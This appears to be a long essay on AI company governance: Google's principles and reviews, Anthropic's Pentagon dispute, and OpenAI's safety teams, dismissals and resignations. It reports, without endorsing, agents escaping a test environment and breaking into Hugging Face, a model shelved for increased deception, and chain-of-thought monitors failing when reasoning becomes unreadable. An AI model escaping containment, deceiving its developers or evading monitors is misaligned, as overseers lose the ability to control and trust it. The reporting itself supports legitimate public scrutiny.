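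The process had several weak points, starting with how projects entered it. According to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a team "can request" a review before launch, but a team that expects an unwelcome answer has a reason not to ask. Business Insider reported that Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China, was not among the first 100 reviews. Few Google projects at the time seem to have needed a review more. Google later narrowed this gap. Its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) states that the company reviewed all its generative AI projects, and that reviews more than doubled that year to over 500.

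More reviews don't necessarily have a larger effect, since five hundred reviews could lead to fifty cancelled products or none. In one case Google described, reviewers of an image generator weighed the danger of faked photographs of people against the value of cheap images to small businesses. Google chose to release the generator with filters and strict testing. That may have been the right decision, but an outsider can't tell whether Google would have added the same filters without the review.

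The review process is weakest at its final stage. The executives who decide the hardest cases are also responsible for the company's revenue, and reviewers can advise them but not overrule them. In its 2018 principles, Google promised that its AI systems would give people opportunities for "appeal", but its summary of the review process includes no appeal stage, either for reviewers whom the executives overrule or for people whom the product might harm.

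In March 2019 Google announced an external advisory council of eight people, including a privacy economist, a philosopher, a former diplomat and the head of a defence start-up. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) set out plans for four meetings that year and a public report, but gave the council no power to make decisions. *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) reported that almost 1,000 Google staff, academics and others had signed a letter objecting to the council's membership. Much of the anger concerned one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google closed the council on 4 April, less than two weeks after announcing it. Reviewers can still consult outside advisers when they choose to.

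Google's internal review process became more routine. Google moved the responsible innovation team into its compliance office in 2022, and its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) presented the move as a sign of maturity. By February 2026, a forum at Google DeepMind had to approve each model release, and other forums reviewed applications, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). A required review before launch is harder to avoid than a review on request, but it enforces only the principles in force at the time, and Google had changed its principles by February 2026.

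### What the documents agree on

Many organisations besides Google wrote AI principles. For *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena collected 84 documents from companies, governments, professional bodies and others. They adapted a search method from systematic reviews in medicine, then read each document and coded the values in it.

| Value | Documents that included it, out of 84 |
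|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

No value appeared in all 84 documents, and the documents agreed less than the table suggests. Jobin and colleagues found that they differed over what each value meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. For example, one company could satisfy "transparency" by publishing its training methods, and another by telling customers that they are talking to a machine.

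The collective action problem is easier to solve when companies agree on a rule that each can check the others are following, such as testing every model for a fixed period before release. An agreement on "responsibility" doesn't require any company to give up something its rivals could notice.

### Whether a code changes decisions

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that each required an ethical choice. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing, and compared their answers with those of a control group. The code had no observed effect on the answers.

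The participants made imaginary choices after a brief reminder, with no manager, reviewer or penalty involved. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a code would work if reviewers used it to block launches. It is some evidence against the idea that staff will behave differently if a company only publishes a code and asks them to read it.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a company also hires people to apply its principles. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Its central idea is decoupling, where a company's daily practice doesn't match its formal policy, or the practice doesn't produce the intended results. For example, a company could run a fairness review on every product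 without making any product fairer.

Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics workers, but managers had deadlines that ethics workers usually had no authority to move. Product teams often asked for advice after they had trained the model, when a serious change would delay the launch. One interviewee recalled the typical response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and had no comparable number for ethics. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

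Some interviewees got changes made. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams build a better product. The tactic is sensible, but it works best for measures that would pay for themselves anyway.

Ethics workers who pressed harder took a personal risk. One left his company because he expected to find a serious problem close to a launch and have to raise the alarm himself, without protection. Many workers mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

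Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Unhappy employees may have been more willing to talk, or the most frightened may have declined, so the sample could be biased in either direction. The study also did not measure whether products improved. Its account of the obstacles is convincing mainly because people in different jobs and companies described the same ones.

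### Why principles work better in medicine

Doctors also work under broad principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' choices, and few people dismiss those as empty. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* that medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors and patients share the aim of improving the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work for companies with duties to shareholders, and may never meet the people their products affect. Medicine's long professional history has also given doctors a detailed sense of good practice, and the profession has tested methods for applying its principles, including ethics committees and rules on consent. Doctors who break the rules can lose their licence or be sued, whereas developers who ignore their company's principles usually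 face no comparable penalty.

Google's reviews and precedents partly supply the methods, but they do little about the conflict between shareholders and the public, and they create no penalty for the company itself. Mittelstadt's comparison also supports the use of principles, however, because it suggests that they can work once courts, licences and professional duties back them.

### The charge of ethics washing

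Ethics washing is the practice of publicizing ethical commitments to avoid criticism or regulation without changing conduct. Wagner (2018) made an early version of this charge in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, arguing that companies were offering ethics as a softer substitute for law. He proposed that a serious ethics process should include regular participation by outsiders, independent oversight, published reasons for decisions and a stable list of standards.

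Google's process meets these conditions poorly. The external council might have provided some outside participation, but it closed almost at once. Google has publicly explained only a few of its decisions. Its list of standards was stable for more than six years, until Google removed the parts that restricted the company most.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts much of the criticism but warns against dismissing all ethical work as public relations because companies have misused some of it. Asking what a company ought to do is still worthwhile, even if the company wants a favorable answer. Ali and colleagues also found it too crude to dismiss ethics work as public relations. Their interviewees were sincere and sometimes succeeded, but a company can employ people who want to change its products and still give them too little power to do so.

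Defenders of public principles also reply, more practically, that employees, customers and regulators can hold a company to a written promise. Employees can quote it in a meeting, customers can ask for it in a contract, and regulators can compare it with what the company did. On this view, even an insincere promise might constrain the company, because breaking it in public is embarrassing.

### Google removes its weapons pledge

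On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications that it would not pursue, including its promises on weapons and surveillance. In its place, Google's *Responsible AI* offered three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google still said it would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

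Google gave several reasons. It said that AI had grown from a research subject into a technology that billions of people used, and that companies no longer had to rely on their own rules because governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks since 2018. It also cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership", and said that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

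The last reason is a company's own statement of the argument from competition. If rivals will do the work anyway, a company's refusal may seem only to weaken its own side. The argument about common frameworks is less persuasive, because Google did not cite any that banned the weapons work it had previously refused.

Anyone could compare the old and new texts. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, accused the company of breaking its promise, but a campaign group can't force a company to keep one. Google had also left itself room to change its list of exclusions, noting beneath the list in its 2023 progress report that it "may evolve".

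In late April 2026, nearly fifteen months after the change, Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". On the same day, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work, arguing that nobody at Google could check how the military used a model on a classified network. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the contract describes the models as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires it to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote on X that the contract's phrase "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon,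 Transformer reported in *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

The 2026 protest against Google's Pentagon deal failed, unlike the 2018 protest against Maven. The 2018 petition had thousands of signatures, and the resignations came while Google was still deciding about Maven. In 2026, most of the known departures followed the deal. Collins reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026) that a Google director left in June, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) covered the departure of two researchers in October. Rivals had also accepted the Pentagon's terms by then, so Google would have lost business by refusing, without keeping AI out of classified work.

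A DeepMind researcher told Transformer that, before the deal, senior management had repeatedly insisted Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist who campaigned against the deal and then left, gives a similar account in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He adds that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, insisted that the company's principles "haven't changed". Turner is not a neutral witness, but the published texts alone show that the weapons pledge had been removed.

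The case supports about half of what defenders of public principles claim. The written pledge made Google's retreat visible, and Google's decision to delete it suggests that it was at least a nuisance. But Google kept the pledge only until it wanted to do something the pledge prohibited. Even the old wording might not have stopped the 2026 contract, since Google could have argued that injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model.

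### Anthropic keeps its limits

Anthropic made the opposite choice with the same customer, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused in February 2026, putting at risk a contract worth up to $200 million.

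President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries.

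Anthropic was defending two specific limits, not refusing military work in general. *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* (The Week) reports that the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran a month later. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes government records that also point to close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic had written its two limits into its contract terms, so the customer could not ignore them without a dispute, whereas Google's 2018 pledge bound only Google, which could delete it.

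Anthropic's refusal is fairly strong evidence that it was committed to its limits. The company may not have foreseen the full punishment when it first refused, but it kept the limits after being punished and went to court instead of giving way. That would be hard to explain as a publicity exercise, even if the company gained some admirers.

The effect on the military's access to AI was much smaller. OpenAI and xAI accepted the "all lawful use" terms, and Google followed in April. On 1 May the Department of War named eight companies, including Google, in agreements for AI on classified networks. OpenAI said it had kept full control of the technical safeguards around its models, which is more control than Google kept. OpenAI and Google took the work although employees at each backed Anthropic. More than 900 Google employees publicly supported Anthropic's limits, and staff from both companies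 filed a court brief on its side.

Anthropic's stand may have influenced the wording of its rivals' deals. Semafor reported in *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) that Google proposed similar conditions during its negotiations, and the final contract mentions both surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the customer may ignore those limits, which makes them much weaker than the one Anthropic lost its place over.

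Courts have since ruled differently on the punishment. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she permanently blocked one of the two supply chain designations. But she also wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). Her ruling therefore protects a company that publicly defends its limits without obliging anyone to buy from it.

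The second designation rested on a different law, with a broader definition of supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit appeal court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on two incidents: Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

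That decision makes unilateral restraint more expensive. In the race models, a careful company loses business to its rivals. Here the customer is the government, which can also exclude the company from other firms' military contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that officials could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but contractors that rely on its models remain exposed unless it wins.

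## Safety teams inside the companies

Google's ethics reviewers mostly judged projects that others had already designed. Companies that build frontier models also employ staff who test what new models can do before release and work on keeping later models under control. Part of their job is to find reasons for delay, so their effectiveness depends largely on how the company responds when they find one.

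### What safety teams do

Before a release, testers give the model tasks that would be dangerous in real life, such as breaking into a copy of a company's network, and record how far it gets. They also attack the model's safeguards, for example by presenting a request for help with a weapon as a chemistry exercise. After the release, other staff set the rules for users, watch for abuse and ban offenders. OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments that these staff pass on what they learn to the teams that design the safeguards.

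Longer-term research deals with models that may become too capable for people to check. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team imitated this problem by having a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, label training examples for the much stronger GPT-4. With the team's best method, GPT-4 did far better on language tasks than the weak model, performing at about the level of GPT-3.5. This suggested that a weak supervisor can get good work out of a stronger system, but GPT-4 still did worse than it could with correct labels.

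Some safety research is already in daily use. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A second program can read this text and raise an alarm if the model is planning something it shouldn't. The method stops working if a new design moves more of the model's reasoning into a form nobody can read.

Companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams. *OpenAI Exodus*, a 2024 account of departures from OpenAI, put the company's Superalignment team at about 20 people, based on an interview with Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders. It described OpenAI's other safety work at the time as broad but mostly routine, with "easy business cases". For example, training a chatbot not to insult customers protects them and makes the chatbot easier to sell. Superalignment's research had no such obvious commercial benefit, so it depended more on management's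 goodwill.

### What gives a team influence

A safety team can warn only about the models it has access to. If researchers get access a week before launch, they may find a serious fault when the company can only delay the launch or accept the fault. They also need to know how the company uses its models internally, since a model can do damage before any customer uses it.

Safety researchers need computing power as well as staff, and they compete for chips with the people who train new models and serve customers. One of the few published figures on how much computing power safety work uses covers only monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

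Who a safety team reports to matters because a manager responsible for the launch date has a reason not to welcome bad test results. Authority to delay a release matters even more, because a safety team without it has to persuade someone who has it.

Staff who object also need protection. From at least 2019, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifetime promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. The practice came to light in May 2024 after Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, the equity he put at risk was 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released most former employees from the promise. Before that, outsiders could not tell whether former staff were silent because they were content or because they had signed.

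### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more of its release process than most companies. Suppose it has trained a model that looks unusually good at hacking.

1. **Testing.** Safety staff measure what the model can do. If it reaches the "High" level, the company needs safeguards before release, such as limits on who may use the hacking abilities. Staff test those too.
2. **The Safety Advisory Group.** This group of internal safety leaders reads the evidence and judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists its options, which range from recommending release to asking for more tests or stronger protections.
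3. **Management.** The group's advice goes to OpenAI's leaders, who can approve or reject it.
4. **The board.** Its Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in May 2024, oversees major releases and can reverse the leaders' decision.

The testers and advisers who know the most about the model can recommend a delay, but only management and the board can order one. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* explains that under the 2023 version of the process, the chief executive also appointed the advisory group for one-year terms and could override it. One argument for this arrangement is that somebody has to weigh the risks of releasing the model against the benefits, and specialists in risk may give the benefits too little weight. But the company's leaders also have to consider competitors and investors.

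The board committee is the main check on the executives who run the company. To use its power, the committee would have to overrule those executives, probably close to a launch, and largely on evidence that the company's own staff had prepared. If staff summarize worrying test results in reassuring terms, the board has no obvious reason to intervene.

Internal safety testing can stop a model. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, cited poor results on alignment tests and more deception. OpenAI's leaders accepted the results, so the case doesn't show what the safety staff could have done if management had wanted to go ahead.

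OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves a bigger gap before release, because it requires safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A team that only checked finished products before launch would not have been monitoring that test.

The process also has some legal weight now. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's and the European Union's rules for frontier models. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices that go beyond the law. Managers who skip one of those extra practices break only the company's own policy.

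Anthropic's chief executive makes the equivalent decision together with a designated safety officer. In 2024 the company gave that job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so the person responsible for the safety policy also had a leading role in building the models. Google DeepMind submits each release to an internal forum. At both companies, as at OpenAI, the people who make the final decision also want the model to succeed.

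### Ethics teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta

Well before the recent upheavals at OpenAI, several technology companies broke up or reorganised teams that worked on the social effects of AI. Google's Ethical AI team studied the harm the company's own technology might do, and its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, expected to publish what they found. In 2020 Gebru and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and energy use. Google told its employees in the group to withdraw the paper or remove their names. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper omitted relevant work and fell below the company's standard for publication.

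Gebru set conditions for complying, including an explanation of who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Pichai apologised for the distress but not for the decision.

Mitchell searched her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. In February 2021 Google dismissed her too, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. It put its responsible AI research under a new head, Marian Croak, who later announced plans to double the staff to about 200. Google was expanding its ethics research just after losing the two people who had criticised it most openly.

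Microsoft's ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, helped product designers turn the company's AI principles into features. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft moved most of them to other teams in October 2022, leaving about seven, and laid off those who remained in March 2023 as part of a cut of 10,000 jobs. Platformer also obtained a recording of the 2022 meeting, in which Microsoft vice-president John Montgomery explained the change by saying that top executives were putting very heavy pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast.

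Microsoft replied that it had increased its overall spending on responsible AI, and it kept a central office that writes its rules. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Both accounts can be true, because the company may have had more people enforcing rules and fewer who sat with designers and asked awkward questions. Montgomery's explanation is also unusually direct evidence of a manager reducing an ethics team because of competition, which is what the race models predict.

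Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most members to the group that builds generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in responsible development and that the move would let the staff support it more effectively. This is plausible, since specialists who work alongside developers can get changes made earlier, but Meta has published little that outsiders could use to check whether this happened.

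### Superalignment and the promised 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, spread over the four years.

OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounds because the 20% applied to the computing power it had in 2023. If that power grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total. The pledge was still far more specific than a line in a list of principles, and it would have been expensive to keep.

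According to Fortune, OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the share of compute it had promised. Leike and Sutskever announced their departures within hours of each other in May 2024. A few days later, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also complained that his team was "struggling for compute". OpenAI closed Superalignment within a year of announcing it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes the company's explanation that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Some members moved to other teams, according to a CNBC report cited in Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*.

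Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI never published how much computing power the team received, so the evidence comes from people who were unhappy with it. But several of them said the same thing, and the company could easily have responded with a figure.

The team's members had been leaving for months. Transformer counted eight safety-minded employees who left around that time, including two Superalignment researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI reportedly dismissed for allegedly leaking information. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Fortune (2024) named at least eight more researchers who had left by August, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Kokotajlo told the magazine that of the roughly 30 people who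 had worked on the safety of human-level AI, about 16 remained.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI reassigned his staff. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, but said he was leaving because he wanted to publish more freely. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left soon after. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that she was uneasy about how the company's culture had changed since so many colleagues left.

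OpenAI created another small team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 to help staff and the public understand the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken up the team and reassigned its six or seven members. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Nothing suggests that Mission Alignment had a say over releases, so its closure probably affected safety less than the end of Superalignment did.

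### Reorganisation in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, left, and Jain took over temporarily. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research executive.

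News of the merger came out on 10 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began the next day. The new structure had barely started, so it can hardly have caused the attack. If organisation was to blame at all, the arrangement under Heidecke deserves at least as much attention.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the report described the change as streamlining before an initial public offering. Senior staff in existing teams each became responsible for a subject, such as biology or cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI responded, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to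 Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

The two accounts mostly agree on who does the work but disagree about whether several specialists under one head of safety are still a team. In the first version of OpenAI's framework, published in 2023, the Preparedness team was responsible for combining evidence on every risk into regular reports for the advisory group, running safety drills and coordinating outside audits. Someone still needs to combine the evidence, because a model might be slightly below the danger level at both hacking and improving itself, yet be more dangerous than either specialist would conclude alone. If Jain or the advisory group does this, OpenAI may have lost little besides the team's name.

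### Three dismissals in the autumn

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all been closely involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that the company had brought in. METR's findings, published in August, had revealed much of the scale of the attack.

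OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. The researchers published their side on 8 October in a letter to the board and OpenAI's safety bodies, and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him which statements it meant or when he had made them. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

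Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had been working on ways to keep models' reasoning readable, board members and executives had supported this work, and he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three denied being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor.

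Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it, though she had asked it to when she no longer needed it. She said the executive's inbox was mixed with her own on her phone, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

OpenAI replied on 9 October with a public statement and, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), an internal memo. The statement, which Financial Express printed in full, referred to a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI did not describe the breach, saying that it keeps employment matters private. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive mistakes made in good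 faith. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported Balesni's opposing view that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

The public evidence doesn't show whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI may have found something serious that it can't fairly disclose. Still, it dismissed three people from the same investigation at about the same time, and at least one of them says he never got a written reason. To reassure its remaining staff, OpenAI could have told each of the three exactly which rule they had broken.

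Google dismissed Mitchell over confidential files in 2021, and OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov over leaks in 2024. Safety researchers constantly handle confidential information, and their work often requires them to share some of it with outsiders. Some will break the rules, but a manager can also use the rules as a convenient reason to remove a critic, and people outside the company usually can't tell which has happened.

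The firings can discourage other employees from talking to outside evaluators, whichever side is right. A researcher who notices something odd in a model might wonder whether an outside evaluator should see it. If she knows that a colleague lost his job over his conversations with the same evaluator, but not which conversation, the safest course for her career is to say less. The dismissed researchers called this a chilling effect, and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they asked OpenAI not to use the firings as a pretext for stepping back from outside auditors.

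In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi quotes three researchers who objected that the access fell short of what Altman had promised.

### Why people resign

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the same week that news of the dismissals broke. Jain was the head of safety, although some reports, including Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, gave Robinson that title. In his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, published in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson wrote that he "led the writing of the safety reports we published with each major launch". The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* adds that he spent three and a half years at the company, oversaw reports for 12 launches and helped draft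 the Preparedness Framework.

Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models do. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his two proposals, which are that companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields and that, before building much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching.

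OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, which supports the claim. Robinson would presumably reply that the company should catch such problems earlier.

He is a useful witness because he saw the evidence behind a dozen releases. But most of the examples in his essay were already public, so it offers informed judgement more than new facts. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he considered staying to fight for change but thought it nearly impossible at the company's pace. He also said that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

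Anthropic, which many people regard as the most cautious of the large developers, has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". He made no specific complaint, but wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI research scientist, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported her fear that advertising revenue would lead the company to break its promises about the adverts.

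These people left for different reasons, so a list of departures can give a false impression of agreement. Hitzig was worried about advertising and private conversations, Brundage wanted to write, and Robinson objected to how OpenAI manages risk. Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher who appears in most lists of the 2024 departures, went to direct research at the Institute for Law and AI. People also leave growing companies for higher pay or a rest.

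In November 2026 California took the complaint about culture to court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, broke its own internal policies and kept testing its models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. It also claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. If the case forces OpenAI to hand over internal documents, they could show how often managers overruled safety staff, which resignation letters cannot establish.

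### Separate from development or part of it

Companies have gone back and forth between having a separate safety team examine the work of the people who build models and placing safety staff among the builders, under the same managers. OpenAI had both arrangements in 2023. Its Safety Systems group worked on the misuse of existing products, and its Superalignment team studied future models.

The argument for a separate safety team is that its members can object without harming their own manager's project. A separate team is also easier for outsiders to track. When OpenAI closed Superalignment, outsiders noticed and asked what had happened to the 20% of compute the company had promised the team. If OpenAI had instead spread the 20 researchers across ten product groups, outsiders could not have counted them, and the company could have cut their budget without an announcement.

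But a separate team is easier to bypass. Superalignment had famous leaders and a public promise of resources but still struggled to get chips. In interviews with Ali and colleagues, ethics workers at other companies said product teams often consulted them too late.

Integrated safety staff who work on a training run can see the model misbehave early and change how it learns, which may be better than adding a filter at the end. The Hugging Face attack strengthens the case for integration, because the danger arose during testing inside the company. According to Kommersant, an OpenAI representative attributed the 2026 incidents partly to a lack of measures for detecting misaligned behaviour and partly to models improving faster than expected. Detecting such behaviour during development requires safety staff who take part in that development.

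The best single piece of evidence for integration is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months after the merger, reportedly because of safety test results. But OpenAI was also facing public anger and several investigations at the time, and might have held the model back under any structure. The dismissals of the three researchers within days of the shelving are evidence against integration. Whatever they did, they worked in a merged organisation and had no independent body to protect them while they disputed the charge.

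A company could combine designs by placing most of its safety researchers with the builders and keeping a small separate group that reports to the board, runs its own tests and can't be reorganised by the executives it checks. The White House accord calls for a step in this direction, an internal team that checks whether a company's technical monitoring works. The separate group would still need good access to the models, because even an independent team can check little if it sees only summaries.

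Nobody has properly compared the two designs. There are only a few large developers, and they change their structures often. Their models also become more dangerous over time, so more incidents after a merger would not prove that the merger was a mistake. Public information is lopsided too. Suppose testers find 50 problems in a model, engineers fix 49, and a researcher resigns over the last one. The resignation makes the news, while the repairs may appear in an appendix or nowhere, so a company can look chaotic from outside even when its safety team is doing valuable work.

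The bias can also favor the company. A company can advertise the faults it fixed and say nothing about the warnings it ignored, and staff who stay usually can't correct the record. Outsiders would learn more if companies published how often their advisers recommended a delay and how often management refused.

### What safety staff can do about the race

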